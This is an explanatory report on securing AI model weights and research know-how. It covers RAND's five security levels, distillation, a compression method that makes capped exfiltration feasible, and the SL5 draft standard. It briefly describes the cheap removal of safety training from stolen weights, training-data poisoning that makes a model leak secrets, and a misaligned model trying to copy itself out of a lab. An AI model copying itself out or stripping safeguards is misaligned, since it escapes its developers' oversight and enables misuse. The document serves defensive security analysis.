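# Model weight and lab security: a shared priority of China hawks and AI safety advocates

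## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and who wants it protected

Weight security means preventing anyone from copying or taking an AI model's trained parameters, or weights, without permission. Weights are the numbers a developer gets from training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, weight security has the support of two groups that disagree about much else: people who fear that China will overtake the United States in AI, and people who fear AI itself, whether because criminals will use it or because it will pursue goals its developers never intended. Both groups usually also want to protect the research know-how behind the models, which is harder to secure.

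### Why a training run ends as a file

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training, not a programmer, sets these numbers. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Pre-training, the first and most compute-hungry stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

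When a training run ends, its entire result is in the model's weights, a list of numbers stored in a file that can be copied like any other. The developer no longer needs the training data or most of the chips to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, put the size of this file in the terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best capability of its time. A file that large is hard to move across a network unnoticed, but it fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

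A file of model weights is very expensive to produce. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, said it concentrated on weights because they are a "unique culmination of many different costly prerequisites". Someone who copies the file doesn't need the chips, data and engineering required to reproduce the weights.

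Running a finished model, called inference, costs very little compared with training one. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 750 words. At that rate, the $78 million for GPT-4's training would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough and dated. Newer "reasoning" models use more computing power per answer because they write out long intermediate steps first. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, but a thief using the model for a single purpose would need far fewer.

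According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs only computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the design chosen before training that determines how the weights fit together. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need for their daily work, and one of them could memorize it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the stolen file. So a defender cannot count on a secret architecture to make stolen weights useless.

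Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of a protected system without permission. Defenders have some natural advantages in preventing the exfiltration of weights. The file is large, so an unusual flow of data may reveal the theft. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model without letting anyone copy it. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the company cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold it. How well a developer can protect the weights depends on who is attacking, and RAND ranks defences on five security levels, from stopping amateurs (SL1) to plausibly stopping the top operations of the most capable states (SL5).

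A thief who takes a model's weights avoids both the cost of training and the developer's controls. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this once the weights are elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could strip out the safeguards, and that they would not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards caution. As of December 2025, the researchers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

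### Algorithmic insights

The know-how behind the models is a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Some apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer further training. Others make a finished model faster or cheaper to run. The definition excludes the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

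Such techniques can substitute for chips on a large scale. The same work found that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a result that needed 1,000 chips would need about 350 a year later and about 45 after three years, on the same hardware. Over a similar period, developers also increased the computing power of their largest training runs about fivefold a year, so the two trends together raised effective computing power more than tenfold annually. The halving rate describes the whole field's progress, however, and much of that progress was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's models, in 2017. The rate therefore does not show how much of the gain any single company could keep to itself through better security.

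Insights are hard to guard because they are often compact, many people need them, and they exist in several places at once. A training recipe may sit in code on a researcher's laptop, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who developed it, so a spy can go for whichever copy is easiest to reach. Outsiders can infer some techniques from how a product behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 specialists in AI and security in 2025, and participants said that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They also rated human spying, and weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. More valuable insights did not seem easier to defend, and the transformer's central idea, for example, is short enough to explain over dinner.

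A defender can gather weights onto a few guarded servers. Protecting insights relies mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This affects how researchers talk to each other, where they travel and what they may read, and the authors expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful to different thieves. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them at once, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that someone who had obtained the technique of learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have gained no usable model, only the ability to improve every language model they could train. Using such an insight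 takes the computing power, data and engineers to train models, so a criminal gang could do little with it except sell it, while a well-equipped national laboratory might prefer it to the weights.

### Distillation and deliberate release

Outsiders can also reproduce a model's capabilities without stealing its weights or the lab's insights. They can use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student to imitate them. The student has its own weights, and its developer still has to supply a model to start from and the chips to train it.

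Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They said the companies did this partly through a grey market of intermediaries that hides where requests come from. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. That is a stronger claim than the accusation of extraction, because heavy use of distillation doesn't show how much it contributed to the companies' models.

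Weight security does not prevent distillation, which uses the answers a model gives to customers. A developer could protect the weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes them valuable. The agencies therefore propose watching accounts for suspicious patterns, subtly degrading the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information between companies.

The last way for weights to leave a lab is deliberate release. A developer can keep a model private, let customers use it through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training code and data. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and two models that OpenAI published in August 2025. Release is irreversible, because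 nobody can recall the copies. It also removes the reason to guard that model's weights, since, as RAND notes, there is no value in securing one copy of a file that everyone has.

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) contrasts China's push for open-weight models with the practice of the larger American companies, which generally keep their weights private and charge more for access. Weight security is therefore mainly a concern about American companies' closed models, which are also more capable on average than the open ones.

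### The camps

China hawks are people whose main concern about AI is that China's government or companies will match or overtake the United States. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) shows this outlook. In the foreword, the chairmen compare the spread of these models to the spread of equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE through American phone networks. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to deal with the consequences. The report also finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. People with this outlook see theft as doubly harmful because the United States loses an advantage and China gains it.

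Safety advocates worry mainly about severe harm from AI itself. That harm could come from misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The thief's nationality matters less to them, since any thief can remove safeguards and escape oversight. They also worry about losing time for safety work, because a developer with a lead of some months can use part of it for testing and repair, but not if a theft wipes out the lead. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and concludes that it makes no sense for America to let the companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states.

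Harjas's title could have come from a hawk, and the labels "hawk" and "safety advocate" are coarse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, belongs to both camps. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), he gave as a primary concern that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and hoped to do so without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for slowing down but adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Hawks' views vary too. The House report regrets that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to the Chinese models, and its recommendations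 open with "Build the American Alternative". Someone who follows that advice will want some American weights published and others protected.

AI developers own the model weights and have always had a commercial reason to protect them, but a theft would now harm others as well. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much a frontier model could affect cybersecurity, Amodei described AI models as tools of global and national strategic consequence. If he is right, a company that spends on security only what its own losses would justify will spend too little, because much of the damage would fall on others. RAND similarly argued in 2024 that leaving security decisions entirely to a company becomes a problem once its responsibility extends beyond its own finances.

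Supporters of open-weight models doubt that keeping weights secret makes anyone safer. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2026 on an industry letter that called open-weight models "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Its signatories argued that hacking or abuse of closed models can be hard to detect, and that a market dominated by a few large closed providers adds to the risk. They included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Cisco and Microsoft. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though they keep the weights of their best models secret.

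Hawks and safety advocates both want the best closed models guarded, but for different reasons, and they can disagree when protection requires giving something up. Harjas argues that racing ahead with insecure labs would hand advanced AI to China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that slowing down would help China. Both worry about the same rival but would give the companies opposite instructions. The two camps' shared support for security leaves open whether they agree on its purpose or on what is worth giving up for it.

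## The RAND security levels and what each would take

What a developer must give up for security depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Ordinary good practice at a technology company will stop most hobbyists, but stopping a top-priority operation by a major intelligence service could mean rebuilding data centres and restricting where researchers work and travel. The usual scale for these threats comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each.

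### How RAND built the scale

The scale rests mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four were former employees of such companies. The rest were security specialists from national security agencies and the wider industry, plus two experts on insider threats. The 18 from AI companies knew the systems well, but the companies would also bear the cost of whatever they recommended.

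*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, drawn from the interviews and published sources. They fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human spying. A vector made the list if it had been used in a known attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Some vectors are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

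The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against the defences of an average technology company. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in bands of 20 points. Social engineering, or tricking staff into giving access, scored 3 even for the weakest class and 5 for the top three. Bribery scored 1 for the two weakest classes but 4 for criminal syndicates. Planting a job candidate scored 1 for everyone except states, where it scored 3 for routine operations and 5 for the most important ones.

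Each score describes a single attempt, so an attacker who can try many times is more likely to succeed than the score indicates. An attempt also counted as a success if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion rather than calculated averages, because many experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures.

"Securing AI Model Weights" uses the scores to sort defences into levels, generally placing each defence at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. On eight of the 38 vectors, the three weaker classes of attacker all scored 1 and states scored higher. A company that has planned only for criminals may therefore have no defence against these eight.

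### Five attackers, five levels

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The same government can therefore fall into two classes, with its routine operations in OC4 and its few most important ones in OC5.

| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
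| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely stop most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop syndicates and insiders |
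| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: can likely stop most standard operations by leading institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

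RAND's wording gets more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system stops "most" standard state operations, but RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 of those a year, so a developer at SL4 that several states target repeatedly could still lose its weights. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to hold.

OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill but already has legitimate access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 list combines the measures for both.

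The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers them as a way to calibrate expectations, not as a standard to certify against. A developer can't make up for a gap in one place with extra effort in another. Excellent encryption doesn't protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on an unguarded server or someone blackmails an administrator.

### What each level requires

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services properly. The company encrypts the weights, logs access to them, requires two-factor login and installs software updates within about two weeks.

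At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices, and the encryption keys are kept in a dedicated management system. Staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tries to break in before the system is considered secure. Most of SL2 is standard industry practice, and the hard part is applying it everywhere. But SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level, and the whole development team may still have access to the weights.

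Daily research starts to change at SL3. Employees can no longer make their own copies of the weights, and even authorised users can't read them directly. They have to use an interface that makes copying hard, and RAND describes three kinds. The first offers only vetted functions, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. The second lets researchers run any code on a secure server but caps how much data can come out. The third is an isolated room where they can work freely but can't bring in or take out any electronic device. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the capped servers, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. It says many existing workflows don't fit any of the three interfaces, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), because those tools need full access to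 the weights.

SL3 also requires an insider-threat programme. The company checks every employee's background, screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data out. In almost 40 percent of cases, colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger.

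At SL4 the defender relies on hardware instead of software at the critical points. The weights sit in physically separate installations, and limited-bandwidth cables or similar devices restrict how much data can leave. All requests pass through specialised chips that can't run arbitrary code. Changes to the code around the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' machines can't propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with experience of state-level hacking groups, and it can veto product decisions. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet these requirements.

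SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for weight security, though they differed widely over which security measures mattered most. In mid-2024, confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for production and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

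At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and there is no procedure for recovering a lost encryption key. Senior officials get personal protection against threats and extortion. If the system fails, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule.

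Serving customers is the unsolved part of SL5, since a model that the public uses can't be on an isolated network. RAND proposes an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks and certificate authorities use to hold secret keys. The device can use a key but has no function for outputting it. An AI version would hold the full weights and output only answers to queries. RAND knew of no such AI device in 2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field needed most. A tamper-proof module for weights was still among the needs, ranking eighth by importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth.

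The number of independent layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent only if its designers believe it would hold after all the others had failed completely. So many layers are needed because of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. The best-equipped states may hold a large stock of them, so a defender has to assume that several layers will fail without warning.

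### Output limits in numbers

Limits on outgoing data are designed for cases where the attacker has already broken in. They protect the weights only because the file is large, so we can calculate how well they work.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it out over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second in about 4.4 hours. If the defender capped outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take about five and a half years. By then the model would be obsolete, and the thief would have risked discovery the whole time.

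A thief can compress the weights before transferring them. Developers already compress models for everyday use, but they can only go so far because the result must run efficiently. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) drops that condition, because a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. The method splits the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest match from a short shared list, and then does the same for the errors that remain. After the transfer, the thief restores performance with a little extra training. In the paper's test, this took a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, and the repaired model lost 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge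 came from the compressed file.

The paper puts the compression at 16-fold. This table applies it to the 2-terabyte file, using the two rates above and RAND's suggested caps for SL4 and SL5.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed 16-fold (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 125 days |
| SL4: 5 percent of the file a year | 20 years | 15 months |
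| SL4, treating the file as a tenth of its size | 200 years | 12.5 years |
| SL5 isolated network: 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 2.5 months |

Compression can make an impractical theft practical when transfers are capped. Without a cap it hardly matters, since either transfer fits into a single night. RAND anticipated this and advised defenders to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which is why the fourth row still looks safe. The SL5 cap is a fixed amount, so for a file of this size it is looser than the SL4 cap. Protection at SL5 comes mainly from the people who must approve each transfer.

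Brown and colleagues also estimate the thief's chance of going unnoticed. If the defender has a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft on any day, a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, a theft that takes 2,000 days has about one chance in 500 million of succeeding, while one that takes 125 days has a 28 percent chance. The 1 percent is an example, and nobody outside the labs knows the real figure.

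The compression result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller than the one in the example. The compressed version used 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to 14-fold compression than 16-fold if the original used 16 bits. Larger models seemed easier to compress. A 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, according to the paper, but this estimate is inferred from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not from test scores. Of the defences tried, the paper favours hidden watermarks in the weights, which can show later where a stolen model came from but don't prevent the theft.

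Caps also limit how many customers a company can serve, because every answer is outgoing data. For the 2-terabyte file, a cap of 5 percent a year allows each installation to send about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 800 tokens of plain text, per second. That is enough for a few dozen people chatting at once, and the tenfold allowance for compression reduces it to a handful. A developer could build more installations, each with its own cap, but each would hold another copy of the weights to guard.

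### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3 and about basic ideas at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are a compromise between these positions, and few of the experts would have defined the upper ones exactly as RAND did.

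Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because a researcher who can use the weights but can't copy them is much less of a risk. The experts also argued heatedly about output limits. Supporters thought that companies could apply them without much harm to legitimate work, while opponents thought them ineffective and harmful. The answer depends on the use, as the figure of 800 tokens a second suggests. A research team that needs only short numerical results would hardly be affected by a cap that would make a public chatbot unworkable.

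The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts disagreed about how great that harm would be and how much the measures would help, and there was little public evidence to settle either question. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who have seen such cases in classified work will naturally judge the threat differently from those who know only the published record.

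RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would probably require help from the national security community, and some of the work could take years. RAND did not rate individual companies, but many of the experts thought that many organisations already had much of what the lower levels require.

Participants in an online forum have had a similar argument about "state-proof" security. One defined it as an 80 to 90 percent chance of withstanding, for two years, a Chinese theft effort that ranked among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year. On this view, SL5 is roughly the right target. Another, who had left a career in formal security work, replied that nobody could protect a file in use against such an effort for two years. This critic thought RAND's list omitted many standard spying techniques and that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain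 rules. In the critic's experience, clients who asked for high assurance rejected the only way to get it, adopted a much weaker substitute and then treated the two as equivalent.

RAND agrees with part of the technical objection. It wrote that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so its SL5 design takes the weights off the internet wherever it can. The objection about willingness is harder to answer, because no engineering can show that a company will accept a rule that slows it down. Even a defence that met the forum definition would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing the weights within two years, which at a constant rate grows to between 23 and 43 percent over five years. Two years of protection may be enough for a single model, because models go out of date quickly, but a developer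 has to protect each new one as well.

### Extending the levels to algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered how the same five attackers might steal research know-how, and defined insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They list 44 attack vectors, most of them from the study of weights. Six are new: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows. Most of the six would be of little use for stealing a terabyte file, but they suit ideas short enough to overhear or photograph.

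The insight levels build on weight security, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. A company can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

Compartmentalisation gets stricter at each level. At ISL2, the company informally limits sensitive research to teams that need it. At ISL3, it defines formal compartments, gives them codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, and enforces the boundaries through its login system. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who gets hired sees only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The RAND report concedes that this rule fits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

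Up to ISL3, the measures would be familiar to employees of any company with valuable secrets, though researchers would start to notice them in their daily work. At ISL4, the company starts to regulate employees' lives outside the office. It sets strict rules for foreign travel, requires staff to report certain relationships, and reviews their publications and social media use. Staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards screen them when they leave secure areas. The company also plants false information so that a leak might reveal its source. It bans wireless internet from research rooms and stops using AI coding assistants that run elsewhere.

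ISL5 bans all remote work on protected insights. Staff may discuss them only in approved places, need a government clearance or an equivalent check, and face further travel restrictions. The benchmark includes on-site living quarters. These conditions are closer to those of a wartime weapons laboratory than a software company, and the authors expect them to be a severe constraint.

Specialists at the workshop mostly accepted that strong protection would be costly and necessary against strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular organisation. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were necessary or good value, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

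### The SL5 Standard

If parts of SL5 take years to build, a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to prevent this. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. In May 2026 it published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is dated March.

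The draft covers only items with long lead times, and it is written as additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Buildings come first because a company can't easily add radio shielding and soundproof walls to a finished data centre. Hardware work also has to start early, because AI chips need built-in features that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine, and chip designers need years to add them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. Staffing takes time too, because the draft calls for graded vetting and continuous monitoring that most companies would have to build from nothing.

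Thiergart and colleagues design for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, where a model's value comes more from work inside the company than from paying customers. Such a model can run on a network with no outside connections, which avoids the problem of serving the public that troubled RAND. The design does not solve that problem for a company that wants to sell access to its best model.

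The isolated network contains smaller zones, called weight enclaves, that hold the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so researchers can't experiment interactively with the weights. Experiments that the AI designs run outside the enclave, in confined environments. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. The paper acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites, at least by current methods. The limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the output that researchers need, so advances in compression would weaken it here too.

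The rooms follow a subset of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, interlocking doors that control entry, and always at least two authorised people inside. The company's own security chief approves the facility, whereas a government official would approve a real intelligence site. The draft says it is unclear whether a company can vet staff well enough without government help, which also matters for proposals for a national SL5 programme. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, or reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

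In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues also aim to prevent sabotage, not only theft, and they count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would work against such a model, including the cap on outgoing data and the ban on unapproved code. Measures aimed specifically at it will probably have to wait for a later version.

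## Why safety advocates want weights secured

Safety advocates were writing about information security by 2019, when Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser described careers in the field as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022), a follow-up to their post, warned of a large risk that advanced attackers would hack the organisations developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Jeffrey Ladish was then one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time. He now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people might misuse AI.

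### Safeguards do not survive a theft

The simplest argument for securing weights is that a thief can undo the developer's safety work. Ladish (2024) described in a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. It was cheap because training a model to refuse dangerous requests only adjusts its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. The developer's filters and abuse monitoring run on its own systems, so they don't protect against misuse of a stolen copy.

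There is good evidence for this from open-weight models, which give everyone the same access to the weights that a thief would have. According to the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, found about 7,000 that users had retrained to have no safeguards.

But removing safeguards only exposes abilities that the model already has, and stealing a model does little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights by early 2024, but thought the models of that time were too weak for this to be a catastrophe. So the argument for securing weights applies to models with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model yet has. For hacking, open-weight models may catch up soon. In mid-2026, the industry expected them to have dangerous hacking abilities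 within a year, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read among safety advocates.

Ladish also doubted that a person or government under enough pressure to steal a model would follow the original developer's precautions. Most plans for handling a powerful AI safely depend on a cautious developer. OpenAI's plan at the time, for example, was to have human-level AI systems do alignment research, but the same systems could just as easily work on making AI more powerful. Ladish's doubt is a guess about motives, and it fits some thieves better than others. A government would have its own strong reasons not to lose control of a powerful system, though it would lack the developer's experience of how the model behaves and would probably be in a hurry.

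### A lead buys time for safety work

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its models safe, as long as nobody steals them first. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. With strong international cooperation, there might be ten years for safety work. If the US government secured a lead for one country, there might be one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have a lead of two to nine months. If the company gave safety work little support, a small team inside it would have a limited share of the chips. The plans that rely on a national or company lead depend most directly on security.

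A scenario from a debate on a safety forum illustrates how theft could leave a leading AI company less time for safety work. The company has a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research, and at full speed it could use that model to build a superintelligent successor in eight months. A rival steals the model but has only a fifth of the computing power, so it would need about 40 months. Neither side knows these figures for certain, and the leader can't rule out that the rival needs only five months, so the leader feels it has to run at full speed. Without the theft, the rival would first have needed at least 12 months, on a cautious estimate, to build a similar model, which gives the leader 17 months in all. If progress is proportional to computing power, the leader could then devote half its chips to safety, finish in 16 months and still be first.

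The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the argument depends on the leader's uncertainty. On the central estimate, the thief is still almost three years behind, because it lacks chips. The leader loses its safety margin mainly because it can't be sure the thief is that far behind.

The argument also assumes that the developer would use the time. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is doubtful when competitors are close. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that ties its safeguards to how capable its models are. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasoned that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down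 significantly on its own because of such a policy. He thought some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Securing the weights does not stop those companies from catching up through their own research. Safety advocates and China hawks often disagree on the separate question of how a developer should use whatever lead it has.

If China catches up by its own efforts, there is no lead left to protect. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, argued in the talk *Security* that lab security would still matter because of sabotage. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress may become so fast that a developer who loses weeks to sabotage never recovers. This would be a reason to protect the training data, the machines and the integrity of the model even if the weights were public.

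### Checking an international agreement

Some safety advocates want governments to agree on limits to AI development, and each government would need a way to check that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might do this. To limit training, the two countries would track specialised chips, because large training runs need many of them, only a few companies make them, and inspectors can count them.

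That approach works less well once a dangerous model exists. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so an agreement that restricts how countries use it has to account for every copy. If one copy gets out, nobody can tell who is running it. According to Scher and Thiergart, one promising method is to keep the weights in a small number of data centres and watch those closely. They write that strong weight security "may be the only chance to monitor inference", and list it among the measures that governments must start years before they need them.

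The argument for securing weights is strong for limits on running models but much weaker for limits on training, which inspectors could check even if the weights were badly protected. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical inspections can often stand in for technical tools that don't exist yet. But inspectors can't find a copied file on an undeclared machine. Chip counts also become less reliable over time. At the rate of improvement they cite, a training run that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later.

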